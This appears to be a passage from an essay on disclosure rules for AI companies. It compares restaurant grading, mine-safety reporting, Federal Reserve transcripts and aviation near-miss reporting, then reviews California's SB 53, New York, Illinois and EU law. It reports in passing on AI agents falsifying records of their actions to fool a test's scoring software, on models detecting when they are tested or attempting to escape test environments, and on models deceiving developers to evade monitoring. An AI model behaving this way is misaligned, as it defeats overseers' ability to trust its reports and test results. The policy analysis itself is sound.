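Before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Cases were already falling by 1996, and in 1998 they fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, but the outbreak had missed the north of the state. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern Californian counties, they found about the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. The effect disappeared once they used a better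 comparison group and corrected the statistical model, which had assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of the grades might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that the method detects an equally large effect across all of it in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own figures, restaurants in Los Angeles had no grade card for about 85 per cent of that quarter. Spillovers therefore look like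 a poor explanation.

Restaurant grades may still improve health. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted in an earlier version of their paper that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so even a sound comparison could miss a substantial benefit. Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg found that salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). But they compared one city with the rest of its state, the same kind of comparison that misled people about Los Angeles.

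Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good reason to think that customers and restaurants responded to the cards. Without the hospital data, though, nobody can tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. Lenient grading is a real possibility, since the Transparency Policy Project reports that grading led to grade inflation in San Diego. The Los Angeles case is still evidence that disclosure improved the scores restaurants had to disclose, but no longer that it made people healthier. The mine study is more convincing partly because Christensen and colleagues counted injuries separately from citations.

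Restaurants disclose much less when they have a choice. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade. Under the unravelling argument, nearly every restaurant would post one.

### The conditions for effective disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies and treated the Los Angeles grades as a model. They argued that disclosure works when people understand the information and use it in their choices, and when the discloser notices those choices and responds as the policy intended. The reanalysis removes the best evidence for the Los Angeles example, but their conditions for effective disclosure are still sensible.

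A grade card meets the first two easily. Leslie told UCLA that the card is easy to understand and that customers see it, without effort, before they decide whether to go in. AI safety documents meet them much less easily. The gaps in specification, enforcement and impact that Shen and colleagues found in training-data laws help explain why.

Few customers could understand a system card. Each company also chooses its own tests, so there is no common scale like the one for restaurants. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures to American home loans, where 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers. They recommend writing for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain the results to everyone else. The Future of Life Institute already does this by giving AI companies letter grades.

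The specification gap means that even an expert intermediary may not get the information she needs. Suppose she wants to know whether a model passed a safety test because it had seen the questions in training. The developer can describe how it filtered its data, but to check, she would need to search the training data for those questions. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires such access. California's law on training data requires only a "high-level summary", and they judged the resulting documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic too vague to protect anyone's data or copyright.

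A disclosure can affect people's choices only if they have an alternative. A diner who sees a C for hygiene can try the restaurant next door, but if every leading model can detect when it is being tested, learning this doesn't help a customer choose between them. And unlike a diner at a dirty restaurant, who mainly endangers himself, a business that buys a model with weak safeguards may mostly endanger strangers.

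Miners were in a similar position, since the people reading the financial reports were investors, not the workers who might get hurt. Disclosure still seems to have protected the miners, so investors may be a more useful audience for AI safety records than users are. Anthropic's prospectus already warns investors about its models, but mostly in general terms. Mine owners have to list every serious citation, even one too small to affect an investor's decision. The equivalent for an AI company would be a quarterly list of break-ins and failed safeguards, in a report that its chief executive had to certify.

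Disclosure also has an impact gap if companies change what they report without fixing the underlying problem. When the United States began requiring labels for sesame, an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little. Leslie warned in Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers graded on report cards might aim for the best grade even if the criteria weren't ideal for them. An AI developer could likewise train its models to do well on the published tests without making them much safer in use.

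All three conditions assume that the disclosure is accurate, so somebody has to check it. Shen and colleagues found that American regulators had largely left food companies in charge of nutrition labels, which campaigners often cite as a model for AI. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. A developer's unpublished tests are harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because nobody can count the tests by examining the model.

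### Rare harms and self-designed tests

Government inspectors write the citations that mine owners have to report. They visit each underground mine at least four times a year, and the owner doesn't choose what they look for. An AI developer designs most of its own tests, decides how hard to push the model, and often sets the threshold for a bad result. A law that penalized bad results would give the developer a reason to make the tests easier. If the law only required the developer to publish whatever tests it ran, the developer could avoid a bad result by not running the test.

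The disclosure rules for mines and restaurants covered inspectors' findings but not managers' private arguments. Transcripts of central bank meetings are a closer comparison for those arguments.

Researchers could measure the effect of the mining rule because injuries are common enough to count across thousands of mines. Severe AI incidents are rare, and there are few developers. Suppose each of nine developers has a severe incident once every ten years on average, and a disclosure rule halves that rate. Over five years there would be about two incidents instead of four or five. But if the rule did nothing, and incidents were independent, there would still be a 17 per cent chance of two or fewer. So even a rule that prevented half of all severe incidents would be hard to distinguish from chance.

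Researchers can get around this by counting events that are less serious and more frequent. Ho and colleagues got a clearer picture of foodborne illness in Los Angeles by looking at the roughly 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases a year as well as the 213 or so hospital admissions. AI researchers could count a model's attempts to escape its test environment, which Anthropic already reports as a rate for one test. But frequent minor events are useful only if they predict the severe ones. Christensen and colleagues checked injuries as well as citations because experts disagree about whether following the rules makes mines safer. AI researchers have far fewer severe incidents to check their measures against.

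## How the prospect of publication changes internal discussion

A rule that let outsiders read internal deliberation would also affect what people say, because they would know it might be read. A rule about inspectors' findings would not have this effect.

### The argument for confidentiality

Most early warnings turn out to be wrong. Suppose staff at an AI company notice 20 strange test results in a year, and one points to a real danger. The company needs to hear about all 20, because nobody can tell in advance which one matters. But an engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read her message has a good reason to wait until she is sure, and by then customers may be using the model. Her managers may not want the message either, because if they overrule her for sensible reasons and she turns out to be right, her message will look in court like proof that the company knew about the danger.

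Staff who fear exposure can write less, agree sooner to avoid recording a dispute, or talk where nobody keeps a record. Ilya Sutskever, for example, sent his memos about Sam Altman as disappearing messages. When staff do this, the company loses warnings it needs, and outsiders gain little because there is no candid record to read.

The argument that publicity makes people less candid is much older than AI. Meade and Stasavage recount that James Madison thought full publicity at the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 would have made the delegates more reluctant to give their true opinions. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made the same case to Congress in 1993. He said his committee could not work well if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public.

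### What Federal Reserve officials said before and after 1993

Greenspan's committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when Congress was putting pressure on the committee, most members learned that the staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what officials said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

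Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other officials gave their views in turn, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each official disagreed aloud with the proposal and how each voting member voted. The votes served as a check. The Federal Reserve had published them both before and after 1993, so the release of transcripts should have affected what officials said but not how they voted.

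After 1993, officials were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the inflation forecasts, but their votes were unaffected. Officials were also less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

The raw counts are less tidy. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, compared 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after it:

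| Among voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken dissents | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Spoken dissents by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| Spoken dissent, then a vote in favour | 27 | 16 | −41% |

Dissenting votes fell even more than spoken dissents, although the votes had always been public. Something other than the transcripts may therefore have reduced disagreement, such as a run of easier decisions. Meade and Stasavage's result depends on whether their statistical model properly accounted for such factors. Swank and colleagues doubt that decisions got easier. Their evidence, a fairly crude measure of difficulty, is that the committee departed from the course it had signalled at the previous meeting five times in the earlier period and eight times in the later one.

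*Revision to “The FOMC”* corrects Meade's 2005 article, cutting the share of voting members who had disagreed aloud from 28 per cent to 11.8 per cent. Swank and colleagues used data that Meade had supplied, and their counts come to 75 dissents in 645 opinions, or 11.6 per cent. The mistake was therefore probably in the article's table rather than in the underlying data.

Swank and colleagues think some of the debate moved elsewhere. The committee consists of governors, who work together in Washington, and the presidents of the regional reserve banks. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that governors discussed policy at a board meeting the day before the committee met, and called this "a much truer give-and-take" than the prepared speeches that followed. The presidents didn't attend the board meeting. Spoken dissents fell by 71 per cent among governors but by only 29 per cent,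 from 31 to 22, among presidents. The larger fall among governors fits the theory, but Meyer joined too late to know whether they had held such discussions before 1993.

### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, asked whether publicity might also do some good. Officials who expect outsiders to read their words have a reason to prepare carefully, which Hansen and colleagues call discipline, and a reason to avoid standing out, which they call conformity. Counting dissents can detect conformity but not discipline.

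The study separated better preparation from conformity by looking at different parts of the meeting. In the first part, members described the economy using material they had gathered over several weeks, and Greenspan said little, so better preparation should show up there. In the second part, Greenspan stated the policy he wanted and members reacted to it, so conformity should appear in this part.

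They also compared newcomers with veterans in the same meeting. Someone with 20 years in the Federal Reserve system already has a reputation, while a newcomer still has to earn one, so publicity should affect the newcomer more. A recession or a difficult decision affects everyone in the room and drops out of the comparison. For each measure of how a member spoke, they estimated:

measure = member's usual level + effect of that meeting + a × experience + b × (experience, counted only after 1993)

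The number b measures how the difference between newcomers and veterans changed. For the number of figures members cited in the first part, b was −0.21 per year of experience. Newcomers therefore gained about 4.2 figures per meeting relative to veterans with 20 more years of experience, roughly half the earlier average of 8.3.

Hansen and colleagues measured the content of speeches with software that sorts words into topics by which ones tend to occur together. Their main sample was the 19 members in office when the news broke. The table gives the change for newcomers relative to veterans, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

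| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Figures cited | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear change | +9% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

When describing the economy, newcomers raised subjects their colleagues had not. When discussing policy, they read out a few long statements full of data and mostly stopped asking questions. Publicity seems to have made them better prepared and less willing to argue.

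To judge which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether others, especially Greenspan, later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, so Hansen and colleagues concluded that preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, though they don't claim that monetary policy improved.

That conclusion is the least secure part of the study. The study measures influence from one meeting to the next by comparing what members said about policy at each. But newcomers had started to talk more like everyone else when discussing policy, so they could appear influential just by raising subjects the committee was going to discuss anyway. The increase in influence within a single meeting is more convincing, because that measure starts from the discussion of the economy, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues.

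The evidence on both sides has weak points. When Hansen and colleagues ran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' extra use of figures in the first part was about as large, although too erratic to distinguish from chance. When they used Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent, newcomers again dissented less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The fall in questions and interjections is better evidence that publicity made the debate stiffer.

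An AI company might lose more candour than the Federal Reserve did. The Fed's policy committee follows rules, like those in an open-government law, that make it hard for all its members to meet secretly beforehand. Nothing similar stops engineers from moving an argument to an encrypted chat. Engineers may also fear lawsuits and dismissal, while the members of Greenspan's committee mostly risked embarrassment five years later.

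### Meta's research after the 2021 leaks

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (The Star, 2025) reports allegations that the company, now called Meta, then had lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research. Six current and former employees made sworn declarations to Congress and handed over thousands of pages of documents, many about children using Meta's virtual reality headsets.

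Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years, gave the most detail in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He wrote that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers reviewed almost every report he published internally and edited the results. He said they told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and that he had to change others to collect less incriminating information. They also decided which colleagues could read his findings. When he objected to their advice, he was told that he might have to answer publicly for what his research had found.

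In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, senators from both parties described a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, bullying and eating disorders (U.S. Senate, 2025). The letter also relayed allegations that Meta used the confidentiality of legal advice to conceal research and ordered staff to destroy data. Cayce Savage led research on youth safety in virtual reality during her four years at Meta. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she said that her time there had convinced her that the company did not prioritise its users' safety.

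Meta disputed that its lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said that they never edit results. One spokesperson, Dani Lever, called the disclosure "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She said privacy law required Meta to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that the deleted material came from an interview with a mother, who had agreed to it. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. The whistleblowers never claimed that Meta had banned such research, and Sattizahn said that they had carried out many of the studies themselves. The number of studies does not show whether lawyers changed the results, but earlier drafts of the reports, with the lawyers' comments, could.

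If the allegations are true, a leak made Meta less willing to learn about harm, which is what defenders of confidentiality fear. The timing fits, though a company facing more lawsuits would probably have tightened its legal review anyway. But more secrecy might not have helped, because by Sattizahn's account the lawyers worried about Meta having the knowledge at all. A company that knows about a danger can be liable for ignoring it. A legal duty to study the danger would address that worry more directly than secrecy would.

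### What secrecy protects

Confidentiality protects people who make careless decisions as well as those who raise honest doubts. A manager who overrules a warning in private may never have to explain the decision to anyone who could object.

Swank and colleagues use a simple model to show that secrecy can make a bad decision more attractive. In the model, a committee has two members, each with an even chance of being competent. A competent member always judges correctly whether a project is safe, and an incompetent one guesses. If outsiders learn that the two disagreed, they know that at least one was guessing and put each member's chance of being competent at one in three. If the two agreed, the chance is three in five. Both members therefore want to hide a disagreement.

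Now suppose the committee should go ahead only if both members think the project is safe, and that outsiders see the decision but never find out whether it was right. If the project goes ahead, outsiders assume the members agreed and rate each of them at 60 per cent. If it doesn't, the members may have disagreed, so outsiders rate each of them at only about 45 per cent. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore approve a project that one of them thinks is unsafe. Outsiders who expect this will trust the approval less. Members of an AI company's safety committee could feel the same pressure if the public treats a launch as a sign that the experts agreed, especially when the harm is too rare to show up soon.

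Staff may also speak more freely if they know that nobody can suppress their warnings. An engineer who expects managers to ignore her concerns has little reason to risk annoying them by speaking up. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattery update might have argued harder if the company had been obliged to publish their objection along with its response. This effect is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the claim that publicity makes people cautious.

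The two arguments can be compared because the benefit of internal warnings depends on both how many staff raise and what share managers act on. Assume that all warnings are equally important and that publicity reduces them by 44 per cent, the same fall as in spoken dissents at the Federal Reserve. A company that had acted on 30 per cent of warnings would then need to act on about 54 per cent of the rest to be no worse off. A company that had acted on more than 56 per cent could not make up the loss even by acting on every remaining warning. Confidentiality is therefore most valuable at companies that already act on many of their staff's warnings, but outsiders can't tell which companies those are without seeing some of the record.

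AI companies can't promise complete confidentiality. In the Musk trial, a jury saw OpenAI's private messages and heard executives' recollections, and nobody had agreed in advance on what would come out or when. Staff already write with that risk in mind, so limited and predictable disclosure might reduce candour less than it would if internal discussion were otherwise completely secret.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

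Aviation has a way to publish candid warnings without exposing the people who give them. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

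The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may telephone for more detail. They remove anything that identifies the person and send back the part of the form with the name on it as a receipt. They then add the report to a public database, and if it describes an urgent hazard, they alert those who can fix it.

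The FAA can't use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. When it learns about a violation another way, it usually waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional, the person filed a report within ten days, and they had no violation in the previous five years. This gives people a selfish reason to report. But the reports are voluntary and NASA doesn't verify most of them, so their number can't measure how often something goes wrong.

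AI companies could copy several of these features. They could send reports to a shared body that can't fire or fine anyone, just as NASA can't fire or fine pilots. That body could give everyone who files a report a receipt, so that a company couldn't later claim nobody had warned it, and could publish the substance of a warning for other developers. The exception for accidents is also worth copying, because a confidential channel for near misses shouldn't let a company conceal a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal.

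Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI researchers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots may fly into the same airport, but perhaps only a dozen people have seen a particular test of an unreleased model, and their managers could easily guess who reported it. Pilots also mostly report their own mistakes, whereas an AI researcher may be reporting her boss's decision. Even if the regulator promised not to punish her, whether she kept her job would depend on whistleblower law and her employer.

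### Four ways to disclose deliberation

An AI company could open its internal deliberation to outsiders in at least four ways:

| Design | What it reveals | Cost in candour |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Who said what, and how others replied | Probably the highest, as staff write for outside readers or stop writing |
| Delayed release | The same, but years after the decision | Lower, though a five-year delay still changed behaviour at the Federal Reserve |
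| Summary of dissent without names | The objections and the company's answers, in the company's words | Probably low, unless colleagues can be punished for what they said |
| Private access for an outside reviewer | The full record to the reviewer, and only conclusions to the public | Probably low, if the reviewer can't punish staff and courts can't obtain the notes |

In the hypothetical case, full release of the internal documents would let an outsider read the employees' objections and the manager's memo about the faulty grading software, in addition to the system card. She would learn about the fifth test, but the employees might raise their doubts in a private chat next time.

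Delayed release would let her see the same messages, but probably only after the model had gone out of use. With a five-year delay, people in late 2026 would be reading about decisions from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This would help historians, and perhaps discourage executives who care about their reputations, but it would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model. A shorter delay would be more useful to the public but would worry staff more.

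In a summary, the company could report that one employee objected because the team had tested the filter only in English, and that another wanted to repeat a fifth test before the release. That is enough for an outsider to ask about the missing test. The Federal Reserve's history suggests that this reduces candour little. Its committee was already publishing short accounts of its meetings, without names, when members argued freely with Greenspan. However, leaving out names protects staff only from outsiders, since the manager who received the objections knows who made them. The company could also hide what staff had asked by writing only that they had "raised questions".

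An outside reviewer could catch that by comparing the summary with the messages. She could also find out from the record whether the manager's doubt about the grading software was honest. The public would then have to trust her judgement, so this design works better alongside a published summary than in place of one.

The Bank of England's rate-setters debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues approve of this arrangement because members have finished their thinking before they read the statements, so publication encourages preparation without stifling debate. An AI company could likewise keep its early discussions private, but ask everyone involved in a release to write down a final position and any remaining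 objection. It could publish a summary without names and let the reviewer see the originals.

Staff could still settle the matter privately and then write matching positions, as the Federal Reserve's governors may have done at their board meetings. The reviewer would therefore need to interview people as well as read documents, especially at a company whose summaries never contain an objection.

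## Laws and outside reviewers that test the public account

An outside reviewer can compare a company's summary with the internal messages behind it only if the company gives them access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that mostly require the largest AI developers to publish documents and report serious incidents. Only Illinois will require an independent audit every year.

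### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can meet this requirement. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version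 for five years.

Two kinds of report go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One summarises the catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The other covers critical safety incidents. Both are exempt from California's public records law, so if Anthropic is right that internal use is the greater danger, the public sees only the reports about the smaller one. From 2027, however, the office will give the legislature a yearly summary of incidents with identifying details removed.

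A developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither rule applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model also has to contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control. The fifth test in the invented release probably doesn't concern such a risk, so leaving it out would be legal. The law also doesn't cover most societal research, such as OpenAI's studies of jobs.

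The duty to report incidents is just as narrow. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

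OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal caused no known injury, so it probably would not count. The attack on Hugging Face might count as the fourth kind, because the agents tried to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a test's scoring software and that nothing they did raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even when the duty applies, the company has to tell officials, not the victim, so a law worded like this would not have made OpenAI email Services Australia any sooner.

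Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. At its April 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every 18 minutes. Fines for several violations would add up, and a court finding that a company had misled the public might cost it more than the fines, especially if it were selling shares.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law | Public | Officials only | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
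|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2026) | Safety framework, and a report with each model | Risk from internal use, incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (2027) | Much the same | Incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2027 and 2028) | Much the same | Incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
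| EU, AI Act and code of practice (2025) | Summary of training data, and shortened safety documents where needed | Full framework, model reports, incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois largely copied California's approach, including its ban on materially misleading statements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after legislators had weakened it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original would have let the attorney general read a company's unredacted safety plan. In the final version, companies send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Legislators also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million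 and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York's office can write rules. This could matter a great deal, because an office that can specify what a report must contain can close a gap without waiting for a new law. An earlier version of California's SB 53 included a smaller power of this kind, letting the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed it.

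Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its whistleblower protection starts in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers with revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year, a requirement that Latham & Watkins (2026) say has no equivalent in California or New York.

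The developer hires the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, and an auditor who wants the work again has a reason to be lenient. The audit also covers compliance with the law rather than the safety of the models, and it is hard to fail an audit against a framework that says only that the company "may consider" a pause. Even so, an auditor can't check compliance properly without looking at internal records. A false sentence in a system card should therefore be more likely to be discovered in Illinois than in California, where no outsider has a regular reason to look at those records.

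The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where outsiders need them to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one of these summaries. The code also asks for outside evaluation of models, with exceptions. It sets deadlines for a first report on an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and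 15 for other serious harm.

The Commission has powers that SB 53 gives to no one. It can demand documents, test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, misleading or incomplete information. If the Commission asked the company in the invented release for all its test results, leaving out the fifth would be an offence. On revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, which is 900 times California's maximum for one violation. But the AI Office doesn't release most of what it receives, so outsiders have to trust it to read the documents carefully and act on them.

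### The first disputes

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

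OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI replied that these are necessary only when a model can also work on its own for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

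OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model can work alone for long periods. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already topped public rankings for completing tasks unaided.

SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith but not for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's honest belief that it had complied would not settle the matter. The committee's notes would help show whether staff read the framework this way before the release or adopted that reading because the model was ready. The attorney general could seek those notes in a lawsuit, while the Midas Project had only the published documents.

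California's Department of Justice told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There are good reasons for such a policy, but it means outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the allegation and found nothing or never examined it.

States can also use older laws. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived the public about ChatGPT's dangers, including to children. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts and relies partly on Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, which carries penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. These are one side's claims, and Uthmeier is an elected official who announced them at a press conference.

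If the case goes ahead, it could test OpenAI's public account more thoroughly than SB 53 does. Deception law isn't limited to catastrophes. The state can also demand internal documents before trial, and it would need them to show that anyone suppressed a warning. If a court counted each deceived user as a violation, 100,000 users would bring the maximum penalty to $1 billion.

### Who may speak

An attorney general often needs someone inside the company to tell her which documents to ask for. Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a financial reason to stay silent. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that they had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up most of his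 family's wealth.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. OpenAI dropped it and released former staff from their promises. Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 may not mean that they were satisfied.

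SB 53 now forbids contracts or policies that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and forbids punishing those who do. If an employee sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

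Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. Such a channel would make news like Microsoft's unreviewed release in India more likely to reach OpenAI's board, if the employee considered the matter serious enough to fall under the law.

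SB 53's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an economist like Tom Cunningham would not qualify. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also covers only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not protect a researcher who goes to a newspaper or posts on social media, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned.

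A federal bill would fill part of the first gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide, whatever their job, when they report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if that failure was legal. It would also bar employers from making staff waive these rights by contract. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to officials and managers, but not to the press.

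### Whether disclosure without sanctions is "transparency-washing"

Monika Zalnieriute's charge of "transparency-washing" applies well to a law of this kind. She argues that companies welcome disclosure duties because they are easy to meet and draw attention away from rules that would limit what companies do. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a related point when he said that SB 53 requires companies only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

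California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* after vetoing a stricter bill. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argued that outsiders know too little about frontier models to write good detailed rules, so the state should first make the facts public. They cited tobacco companies, which publicly denied that smoking was dangerous even though their own research had shown it was. They listed third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information sharing as the key means of checking what companies say.

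This answers the objection well but is a weaker defence of the law California passed. In SB 53's findings, the legislature names whistleblower protections and public information sharing as "key instruments" but leaves out third-party evaluations. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, a company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that there were none.

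Zalnieriute's charge still goes too far if it means that SB 53 changes nothing. Before 2026, OpenAI's framework was voluntary, and a watchdog that caught the company breaking it could only complain. SB 53 made following the framework a legal duty, so The Midas Project could allege a violation of the law. The law's weakness is verification, which California mostly leaves to companies and the reviewers they invite.

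### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

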